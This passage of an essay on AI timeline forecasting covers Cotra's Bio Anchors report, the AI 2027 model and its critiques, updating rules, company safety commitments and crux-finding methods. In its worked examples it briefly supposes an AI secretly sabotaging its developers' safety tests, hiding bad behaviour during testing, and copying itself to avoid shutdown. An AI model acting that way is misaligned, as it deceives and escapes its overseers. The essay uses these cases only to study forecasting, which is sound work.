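Cotra estimated the amount of computing using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". A low one was the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. The highest was all the computing that animal nervous systems have done during evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. The estimates in between were for a program about as large as the brain, and they varied with the length of the tasks it had to learn. She weighted the estimates by how plausible she found them, and her median date was about 2050.

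By 2026, many people who follow AI closely thought this was far too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander wrote that most of the report had held up very well. Cotra had roughly foreseen the growth in data center spending, and AI had improved largely because companies used more computing, as she assumed. He thought the report went wrong mainly by underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and he put the real figure at about 200%.

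A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose that the computing needed in 2020 was a trillion times what companies were using, a gap of twelve factors of ten. Alexander says Cotra's model and a later version of it expected *effective* computing, which counts both the amount of computing and the gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6 times a year. He puts the actual growth at 10.7 times. The number of years needed to close the gap is then

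12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

Starting from 2020, the gap closes in the early 2040s at the slower rate and in the early 2030s at the faster one. (Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual yearly growth in computing alone, without better algorithms, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.) Correcting the full models, which are more complicated, has a similar effect. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into it in 2025, he got 2030.

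Cotra had based her 30% mainly on one study of image recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match the performance of one such program had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She lowered this figure because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test of image recognition but could not yet aim directly at an AI able to transform the world. Even without that reduction, her estimate would have been much too low. Later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and recognizing those images had become an easy task.

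Cotra's report warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input, and that many readers would want to change her assumption. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous critic, noticed this passage and said that a complicated model might depend on one or two weak guesses, though he thought the most important one was the falling price of computing. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, objected that Cotra had used single values for inputs that should have been ranges. Ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms. As it was, the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander considered current in 2026.

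A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, then found a problem that Alexander's diagnosis had left out, and Alexander shared it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. But most of these comparisons have nothing to do with algorithms in 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later.

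Suppose someone had used the same comparisons in 2000 and concluded that the algorithms of that year were 300 times less efficient than the brain. Improving by 30% a year makes algorithms about 190 times more efficient after twenty years, so she would have expected the brain to be less than twice as efficient as the algorithms of 2020. Cotra's method still put the gap in 2020 at 300 times. Correcting the growth rate to 200% a year makes the contradiction worse, because algorithms would then improve more than a billionfold in twenty years. If Schneider-Joseph is right, the corrected model's date of 2030 may be partly luck.

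A rejoinder on LessWrong argued that Alexander had let Cotra off too lightly and that Yudkowsky's objection to her whole method still stood. The argument was roughly this:

1. Multiplying rough guesses works if each guess is wrong by only a small factor.
2. People can guess that well only about things they understand.
3. In 2020, nobody understood what determines how much computing a human-level AI needs.
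4. So Cotra's guesses about it had no reliable connection to the truth, and averaging them could not create one.

The rejoinder argued that the nematodes were a sign that something was wrong, since the computing done by individual worms has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an AI. Alexander had answered such complaints by saying that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The rejoinder compared this to an economist whose growth forecast gives weight to both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, a government would have reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

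The argument is persuasive about the anchors but goes too far if used to dismiss the whole model. Cotra's claim that progress would depend on effective compute was separate from the worms and could have turned out false. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation obsolete, which Alexander thinks has not happened. The rejoinder is that models have improved by working longer on each answer, since OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter answered that working longer gave a single large boost and soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person.

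As in the dispute over Open Philanthropy, both sides treat the date as more settled than it is, since they could only compare an old forecast with newer ones. The error in estimating how fast algorithms improve is much better established, because researchers have measured that rate.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* no longer needed to compare AI with brains, because they could extrapolate from what AI systems could do. Their timelines model estimated when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do an AI researcher's programming about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two versions worked as follows:

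1. It started from METR's measurements, which showed that the best AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, with an 80% success rate.
2. It assumed that this length of task would at first double every 4.5 months.
3. Each forecaster chose the length at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years.
4. The calculation then brought the date forward to allow for AI speeding up research.

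The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he had assigned a 45% probability to steady doubling, 45% to doubling that speeds up, and 10% to doubling that slows down. On the accelerating curve, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the code and objected strongly to this curve. As titotal (2025) shows in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, it becomes infinite after a fixed time, however low it starts. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the next about 3.6, and the sum of all of them, even infinitely many, is

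4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The table gives the time to reach each forecaster's threshold before adjusting for faster research, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. The last row uses an absurdly low starting ability, which a Reddit user tried in the published code.

| Starting task length | Superhuman coder at | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
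| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

If every doubling takes the same amount of time, the forecast depends heavily on where AI starts and how much it has to be able to do. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a starting point 60 billion times lower delays the result by only about 15 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the 10% figure. The original model gave this figure no range of uncertainty, and titotal found little argument for it.

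Lifland's defense is that AI will eventually do better than people at tasks of every length, so the measured length must at some point become infinite. He also thinks that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 500 years takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. The rate is the model's most influential number, and he set it by tacit judgment. He wrote down how hard various jumps seemed to him before working out what his answers implied, then chose the rate that fitted them best. This was a sensible way to avoid choosing a rate because of the date it would produce.

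METR had measured only 11 AI systems, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the data almost equally well, so the data could not settle which was right. One curve rose to infinity by 2030, while the other had AI doing tasks that take a few months by then. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to the past. That objection is reasonable if growth will speed up for reasons that had not yet taken effect, but then the past data can't be used as evidence for the faster curve either.

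Some of the published material was also misleading about how the forecast worked. The version the authors preferred began with a curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, but the simulation never used that curve. It used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that team members shared as the prediction of *AI 2027* did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

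The authors thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors and promised corrections. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that publishing the least bad model available was better than publishing none, because other people could run it with their own assumptions. The response *The practical value of flawed models* mentions that its author had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero in the published code, because the curve looked suspicious.

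In December 2025, the group published a new model. With middling values for every input, the old one had put a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth accelerated, and the new one put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about how task length grows | 1 year |
| A smaller effect from AI helping with research before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
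| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing that research experiments need | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from improving the model, and a smaller part came from new data about AI. The old version contained a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime, and an unnoticed assumption that research does not get harder as the easy discoveries run out.

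The revision left the task-length thresholds as uncertain as before. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but the data didn't exist. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had added this as one of three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding, because the speedup required for full automation is clearer than the required task length. Each author chooses how to weight the three methods.

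### What a model shows about its maker and what it can hide

Publishing a model is good evidence that a forecaster is willing to let others find her mistakes. Critics knew where to look because of Cotra's remark about algorithms, and titotal needed the published code to discover that the fitted RE-Bench curve had no effect. They could not have done this with only the final estimates. A forecaster who made the same errors in private might seem more careful than Cotra or Lifland only because nobody could check her reasoning.

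A model can also help readers see how a forecaster responds to correction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records when its authors changed their median dates for AI that matches the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Lifland moved his from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, largely because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. He moved it back to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 in November after seeing early results from its successor. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of the argument behind the team's preferred model. These changes are evidence that the calculations influenced both men's beliefs. If someone's forecast stays the same after critics find large errors in the model behind it, the forecast was probably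 based on something else.

Readers can't tell from a model whether its maker reached the conclusions before building it. Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 when the team began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, more than a year before METR published the measurements that the model extrapolates. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to a later year would have taken a great deal of work, and that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning. He has also acknowledged that he probably adjusted some inputs, without meaning to, toward what he already believed. Readers who thought the year 2027 was the result of a calculation were therefore mistaking a tacit judgment for the model's output.

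The final forecasts are also partly tacit, because the authors adjust the model's results. Lifland's version of the December model put the automation of coding in late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes. Meehl accepted that people sometimes need to overrule a formula. For example, someone who knows that a professor has just broken his leg should ignore a formula's prediction that he will probably go to the movies tonight. But experts who are free to make exceptions usually make too many, and do worse than the formula alone. Lifland at least had some reason for his adjustment, since he had also moved the earlier model's date back and later thought he had been right to do so.

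Long reports and precise numbers can also win credibility with readers who never examine the assumptions. Readers can guard against this by finding the input that would change the answer most and checking where it came from. In Cotra's report, that input came from one study of image recognition and an intuitive adjustment. In the first AI 2027 model, it came from Lifland's sense of how hard it is to get from one length of task to the next.

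The absence of an explicit model is weaker evidence against a forecaster than it may seem. Kokotajlo says that *What 2026 looks like*, which got many steps right, came almost entirely from intuition. Over a decade, he had learned to put some trust in his sense of where AI was heading. But in December 2025, when his intuition suggested faster progress than the new model did, he mostly followed the model. By August 2026, he had moved the date when he expected coding to be automated about two years earlier.

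## Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Kokotajlo moved his dates when new measurements arrived, but readers can judge whether he moved them far enough only if they know what he would have counted as evidence beforehand. The philosopher Karl Popper held scientists to a similar standard. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that a theory is scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how much starlight would bend as it passed the sun, and astronomers could have found it wrong when they measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, whose followers could use the same feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one.

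The claim that AI will one day surpass people at everything fails Popper's test of falsifiability, because it could always come true later. The claim that AI will never write a great novel is riskier, since one such novel would refute it. An enthusiast would have to add a date to the first claim to make it comparably risky.

Probabilities are harder to test than flat predictions. If a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would contradict her. Popper knew that no run of results strictly contradicts a probability, because even a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. He proposed that scientists agree to treat very improbable results as refutations. That works for coins because anyone can toss them again, but nobody can rerun the century to see how often AI causes a catastrophe. The forecaster can still say in advance which observations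 would change her estimate, and by how much.

### Why the absence of bad news has to count

Suppose this forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will catch an AI secretly sabotaging its developers' safety tests in the next two years. She says that such a discovery would raise her estimate of a catastrophe from 10% to 30%. Either researchers will make the discovery (E) or they won't, so the probability she now gives to a catastrophe (C) has two parts:

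P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

0.10 = 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × P(C | not E)

P(C | not E) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05

If two years pass without a discovery, she has to lower her estimate to 5%, because her present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Writers on LessWrong call this rule conservation of expected evidence. If she planned to stay at 10% when nothing turned up, her expected future belief would be 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 10% = 14%. She would then expect to become more worried on average, for reasons she already knows about, so she should be more worried now.

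Someone who would be alarmed by bad news must be somewhat reassured by its absence, by an amount that depends on how likely the bad news was. If hardly anyone is looking for sabotage and she thinks there is only a 2% chance that any will be discovered in two years, then two years without a discovery should lower her estimate from 10% to about 9.6%.

People on both sides of the argument about AI risk break this rule. Some worried people treat an AI's bad behavior in tests as a sign of danger and its good behavior as a sign that it has learned to hide. The possibility of hiding does make good behavior weaker evidence of safety. But if bad behavior would raise someone's estimate of the danger, good behavior has to lower it at least a little. Skeptics make the same mistake if they treat an AI's failure on a hard test as evidence of its limits and its success as evidence only that the test was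 poor.

The rule also helps with evidence that seems to support neither side. METR's early measurements of task length suggested that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks in about five years, or perhaps half that. One commentator saw this only as evidence against the shortest timelines. Another replied that if an estimate of twenty years would have lengthened the first commentator's timelines, an estimate of five should shorten them. Both could be right about different people, since the result should have led someone who expected such AI in 2027 to push the date back and someone who expected it in 2060 to bring it forward.

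### Excuses for failed forecasts

People who haven't said what would change their minds can usually explain away a failed prediction. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two common *belief-system defenses*, saying that the predicted event almost happened and saying that it will still happen eventually. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* lists several more. The table gives examples of how each side in the AI debate might use four of these defenses.

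| Defense | Someone worried about AI | Someone skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| It almost happened | Engineers stopped the system just before it did serious damage | The AI barely reached the gold-medal score |
| It is only late | Powerful AI will arrive in 2030 instead of 2027 | Progress will stall next year instead of this year |
| Something unexpected interfered | Export controls slowed everyone down | Nobody could have known that companies would spend so much |
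| It was the right mistake to make | Too much caution is better than too little | A false alarm would have done more harm |

Any of these defenses can be true. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the minimum for a gold medal that year, so Christiano could have said that he almost won his bet with Yudkowsky, but he simply conceded. A close call is a fair excuse only if the forecaster also admits when her successes were close, and people rarely have a reason to bring those up. In his 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock reported that experts tended to cling to their theories after the facts went against them, especially those who most wanted simple explanations and firm answers.

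A forecaster who says that her prediction is only late should still lose some confidence in it, and she can calculate how much. Suppose she gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving in each of the years from 2026 to 2029, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. If 2026 and 2027 pass without it, the three remaining possibilities are equally likely, so the chance of "later or never" rises from 20% to 33%. She can still think that AI will probably arrive by 2029, but with 67% confidence instead of 80%. If she only moves the dates and remains 80% sure, she has ignored two years of evidence.

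Tetlock also measured how far experts fell short of such corrections. He asked them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Their answers determine how much confidence each expert should lose when events surprise them. Collins reports that in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes, who draw on many ideas, made about 59% of the required change, and hedgehogs, who rely on one, made about 19%.

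Suppose an expert is 80% sure that AI progress is slowing. She gives an AI a 20% chance of passing some test this year if she is right and an 80% chance if her rival is. If the AI passes, her odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, which means her confidence should drop to 50%. A typical fox would end up at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%. Tetlock and colleagues report that in the later tournaments, reacting too little to news was a bigger problem than reacting too much.

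### Conditions that people have published

Christiano was unusually exact when he said that a gold medal at the Olympiad would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He didn't say what his probability would be without a gold, but he gave the medal an 8% chance, so by the rule of expected belief he should have ended at (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92, or about 23.7%. A large change after an unlikely event is consistent with a very small change if the event doesn't happen.

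Forecasts by companies are usually much vaguer. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to make this forecast testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He noticed that the company had written "we expect" in its blog post but had told the government, more weakly, that such systems "could emerge". He settled on about 50% as a fair reading of the company's probability, and put his own at about 6%.

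Greenblatt then said powerful AI should be able to run AI research with almost no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work at most individual companies, and do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, he counts the forecast as false. But he warned readers not to conclude too much from that alone. The likelihood ratio is 0.94 / 0.50, or about 1.9, in his favor if the forecast fails, and 0.50 / 0.06, or about 8, in Anthropic's favor if it comes true.

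Because July 2027 was a long way off, Greenblatt also worked out what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right. He took the schedule in *AI 2027* and compressed it to 60% of its length:

- **March 2026:** AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that would take an engineer a day.
- **June 2026:** engineers are almost three times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks.
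- **September 2026:** engineers are about five times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months.
- **December 2026:** AI can do virtually all research engineering.
- **March 2027:** powerful AI exists.

Anthropic never endorsed these milestones. They follow from its forecast only if progress is fairly smooth, as Greenblatt assumed. A company that expected a sudden breakthrough could miss all the early milestones and still be right, and Greenblatt himself thought that powerful AI this soon would probably require a breakthrough. The milestones were still more useful than Amodei's prediction about the share of code that AI would write because, as Greenblatt pointed out, that share is a poor measure of how much faster people work. Anthropic's employees had estimated their own speedup at only 20% to 40%, although AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

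Greenblatt also said he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15% if, by June 2026, engineers were about three times as fast and AI usually completed tasks of several weeks. This implies he thought such progress was about 2.8 times as likely if powerful AI was coming by early 2027 as if it was not. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the schedule, he would expect powerful AI sooner, but he gave no number for this case.

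In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several new models had beaten his expectations. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He had moved in the direction he promised, but he had not promised an amount, so readers can't check whether he moved too little or too much. He also admitted that his new numbers might change if he thought about them again.

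Critics of short timelines can also say in advance what would change their minds. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) answered *AI 2027* with about twenty predictions for the end of 2027. Some are fairly easy to check, such as the prediction that the market for AI companions will at least double. Others are much more open to interpretation, such as the predictions that "nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI still can't tell novel funny jokes "except by accident". Lunt thinks AI will eventually be a major problem but doubts that it will be one by 2027.

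| Writer | What would count | Deadline | Promised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 contest | Transformative AI by 2040: from 25% to perhaps 40% |
| Greenblatt | Engineers work about three times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of several weeks | June 2026 | Powerful AI by early 2027: from 6% to about 15% |
| Greenblatt | Faster progress than he expected, but slower than the schedule | During 2026 | Shorter timelines, with no number |
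| Lunt | One or more of about twenty predictions fails | End of 2027 | None stated |

Lunt said that if he was right and *AI 2027* was wrong, readers should learn to be skeptical of elaborate academic reasoning, but he did not name a lesson for the opposite result. If his success would be evidence against elaborate forecasts, his failure must be evidence in their favor. He also predicted that at the end of 2027 he would still believe that AI made him less than 25% more productive as a programmer. That prediction is about his own opinion and leaves out what would change it.

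Lunt's list is also a weaker test of *AI 2027* than it appears, since Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the predictions as a median forecast. Kokotajlo asked Lunt by what year he thought a superhuman coder was as likely as not to exist. Lunt answered 2050 but called the number essentially worthless. That date still separates his view from *AI 2027* more clearly than most of his list does.

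### How far a panel moved

People who publish what would change their minds may be unusually willing to change them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a more representative group. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked a panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. It asked again in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

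| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The outcome people thought most likely changed somewhat more than the averages did. The share of experts who considered electricity's level the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose the level of credit cards in 2025 and that of electricity in 2026.

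Whether these changes were too small depends on what the panelists had expected. They had reason to change their views if they had expected AI progress to slow, but not if they had foreseen in 2025 how much AI would improve. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half the gap between the groups, which makes sense if the news surprised them more. But the institute hadn't asked panelists in 2025 what they would believe if AI progress was fast, so we can't compare how much they changed their views with how much they said they would.

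When the same survey opened on April 20, the best AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, by METR's measurements. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. At least four fifths of the growth that the two groups expected by December had appeared within three weeks. Greenblatt's extrapolation had also reached three hours only at the end of the year. If the Forecasting Research Institute had asked panelists how their forecasts about AI in 2040 would change if the figure passed three hours by June, it could now check whether they changed their minds as much as they said they would.

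### Promises to act when evidence arrives

AI companies have made promises about what they will do, and these matter more to other people than what the companies' leaders will believe. In an *if-then commitment*, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky, who set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, used the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still support the same commitment, because those who think it is decades away expect the promise to be very little burden.

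Anthropic published an early version of such a commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. In May 2025, it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it followed the policy and released the model with stricter safeguards. This tested whether the company would act on uncertain evidence, but it was an easier test than a pause would have been, since the company could still release the model.

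Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

Someone who thinks this broke the original promise could reason like this:

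1. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is costly.
2. The main cost to an AI company is losing ground to its competitors, as everyone knew in 2023.
3. The rewrite removes the promise when competitors are close.
4. So Anthropic withdrew the promise in the very situation it was for, which amounts to breaking it.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that the policy always allowed revisions, and that the company announced this one openly. The October 2024 version already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability level without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. A pause by one careful company might also achieve little if less careful companies continued.

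If breaking the promise means reaching the condition and then refusing to pause, the fourth step goes too far, because Anthropic had not announced that its safeguards had fallen short. Withdrawing a promise beforehand is more honest than quietly ignoring it later. But the first three steps are strong, and pointing to the earlier exception doesn't fully rebut them. The 2024 exception required a competitor whose conduct posed a serious risk to the world, which is a much less ordinary situation than lacking a significant lead. Anthropic also said that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the government to act.

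Whether the change was an honest revision also depends on what Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026. Intense competition is a poor reason, because the company could easily have predicted it. The lack of regulation is a better reason if its leaders had good grounds in 2023 to expect that governments would soon hold every developer to similar rules. In either case, outsiders now have reason to give less weight to the next demanding promise by an AI company. A company could make such a promise more credible by stating when it may change the terms. It might promise six months' notice of any change and rule out changes once a model's test results come close to the threshold.

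### Whether anyone can foresee the evidence

The natural objection to asking people what would change their minds is that nobody can foresee what evidence will matter. A list written in 2020 might have omitted the developments that later changed most people's minds about AI. Keeping strictly to such a list would mean ignoring the most important evidence, but writing it seems pointless if one is going to depart from it.

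Greenblatt's experience partly supports this objection. His 2025 schedule had AI completing huge software projects that are easy to check, such as rebuilding a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). He expected this in about October or November 2026, shortly before AI fully automated research engineering. By March 2026, Claude had written a different compiler almost entirely on its own, and he had seen AI complete other projects that would take people months or years. Yet AI still showed poor judgment in research. He had roughly the right milestone but wrongly expected it to come with much broader abilities.

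Writing the forecast down still helped, because Redwood Research could later identify the mistake precisely. Greenblatt had expected AI to handle tasks about 4 times as long as it could on METR's tests, if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He now put the factor at about 20 and thought it could be well over 100. A forecaster who had only said that AI was improving quickly might have taken the same events as confirmation.

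The objection is therefore right that a list of conditions shouldn't be treated as complete, but an incomplete list can still be useful. A forecaster can also commit to something that doesn't depend on predicting what evidence will appear, such as reviewing her estimate every three months and explaining any change. Lifland and colleagues say they intend to keep updating their timelines as new evidence and analyses come in.

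Regular reviews also let observers apply the rule of expected belief to evidence that nobody predicted. A forecaster who makes many small changes, nearly all in the same direction, is probably reacting too slowly, since she could have anticipated the next change and made it already. Lifland's median date for expert-level AI moved three years earlier and then all the way back. Those moves show no steady drift that he should have corrected sooner, though they don't prove that any of his dates was right.

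## Cruxes and adversarial collaboration

Two people who want to settle a disagreement need evidence that matters to both of them. A forecaster can say in advance what would change her mind and still pick evidence that nobody on the other side cares about. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the disputed matter. If a man opposes a new bridge only because of its price, the price is a crux for him, and arguing about how the bridge will look won't change his mind.

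CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning in workshops, calls a crux that two people share a *double crux*. Suppose Maria thinks that schoolchildren should wear uniforms and Tom thinks they should not. A further claim is a double crux if it meets three conditions:

1. Maria believes the claim and Tom does not.
2. Maria would stop supporting uniforms if she learned that the claim was false.
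3. Tom would start supporting them if he learned that it was true.

In CFAR's example, the claim is that uniforms reduce class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. After finding this claim, Maria and Tom still disagree about uniforms, but they agree on what the answer depends on, which someone might be able to measure. If the claim is still too vague to test, they can look for a crux beneath it.

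CFAR advises people to define their terms, list their cruxes separately and compare lists. Each person should then imagine losing the argument about the shared crux and ask whether they would change their mind about the original question. This step guards against naming a reason that sounds respectable but has little to do with the belief. CFAR concedes that some people have no single crux. They may have eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. Many people who worry about AI seem to be in this position.

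There is little evidence that double crux works better than ordinary careful conversation. In the version of *Double Crux* written for CFAR's handbook, Sabien describes its status as "Preliminary/tentative". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the original essay suspected that the crux itself might not help much, and that people mainly benefit from having something to work on other than winning.

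### Adversarial collaboration among scientists

Scientists have a more formal method called *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to agree on tests or find the source of their disagreement. The Effective Altruism Forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to Daniel Kahneman. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes a procedure in which both sides agree on experiments and carry them out with the help of an arbiter.

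Their dispute was about a description of a woman named Linda. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people who read it often thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig claimed that this error disappears when researchers ask how many people in a group are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. He also thought that some people had taken "bank tellers and feminists" to include everyone who was either, and he proposed clearer wordings for him and Kahneman to test.

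The experiments did not end the argument, because Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted the results differently. FORRT's catalog entry for the paper, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists one replication, from 2021, with mixed results. People still made the error about Linda, and the researchers found no support for Hertwig's explanation, but people did not make the error when given a second description, of a man named James.

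The method was also older than its inventors had thought. In an *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had told them of a similar earlier collaboration with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had disagreed with each other.

Adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side giving in. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey that asked scholars whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. One respondent explained that the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. Sometimes the two sides turn out to have had little to argue about. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, tested rival theories about whether political ideology predicts how well people revise their beliefs in response to evidence, and found only very small effects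 in two studies with 6,181 participants.

These scientists could at least run experiments, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe have to find future events that would be informative and then wait for them.

### Two measures of a crux

CFAR's definition assumes that people either hold a belief or drop it, but people who disagree about AI risk mostly assign probabilities to claims. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, therefore measures the quality of a crux in two ways.

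*Value of information* is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. It depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a probability *p*, using logarithms to base 10, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

If U is the catastrophe in dispute and C is the possible crux, the value of information is the present uncertainty about U minus the uncertainty the person expects to have left after learning the answer to C:

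VOI = H(U) − [P(C) × H(U | C) + P(not C) × H(U | not C)].

In an example from the report, Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will soon copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will put the risk at 28%, and otherwise at 15.7%. Then

VOI = 0.2173 − (0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888) ≈ 0.0045.

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.2173 to her. Her crux is worth about 2% of that, which makes it a good crux by the study's standards.

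*Value of discrimination* is how much two people can expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, the size of the disagreement is

D = (*a* − *b*) × [log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − log(*b* / (1 − *b*))].

This adds up what each would gain, on a logarithmic score, by adopting the other's probability if the other was right. The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement after the answer:

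VOD = D − [*w* × D(if C) + (1 − *w*) × D(if not C)].

The weight *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, computed from the geometric mean of their odds. If the result is positive, they can expect to disagree less, and C is a *convergent* crux. If it is negative, C is *divergent*.

The best convergent crux in the study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and escape deactivation "in the wild". The report works through the numbers for two participants, Blake and Yael (both aliases).

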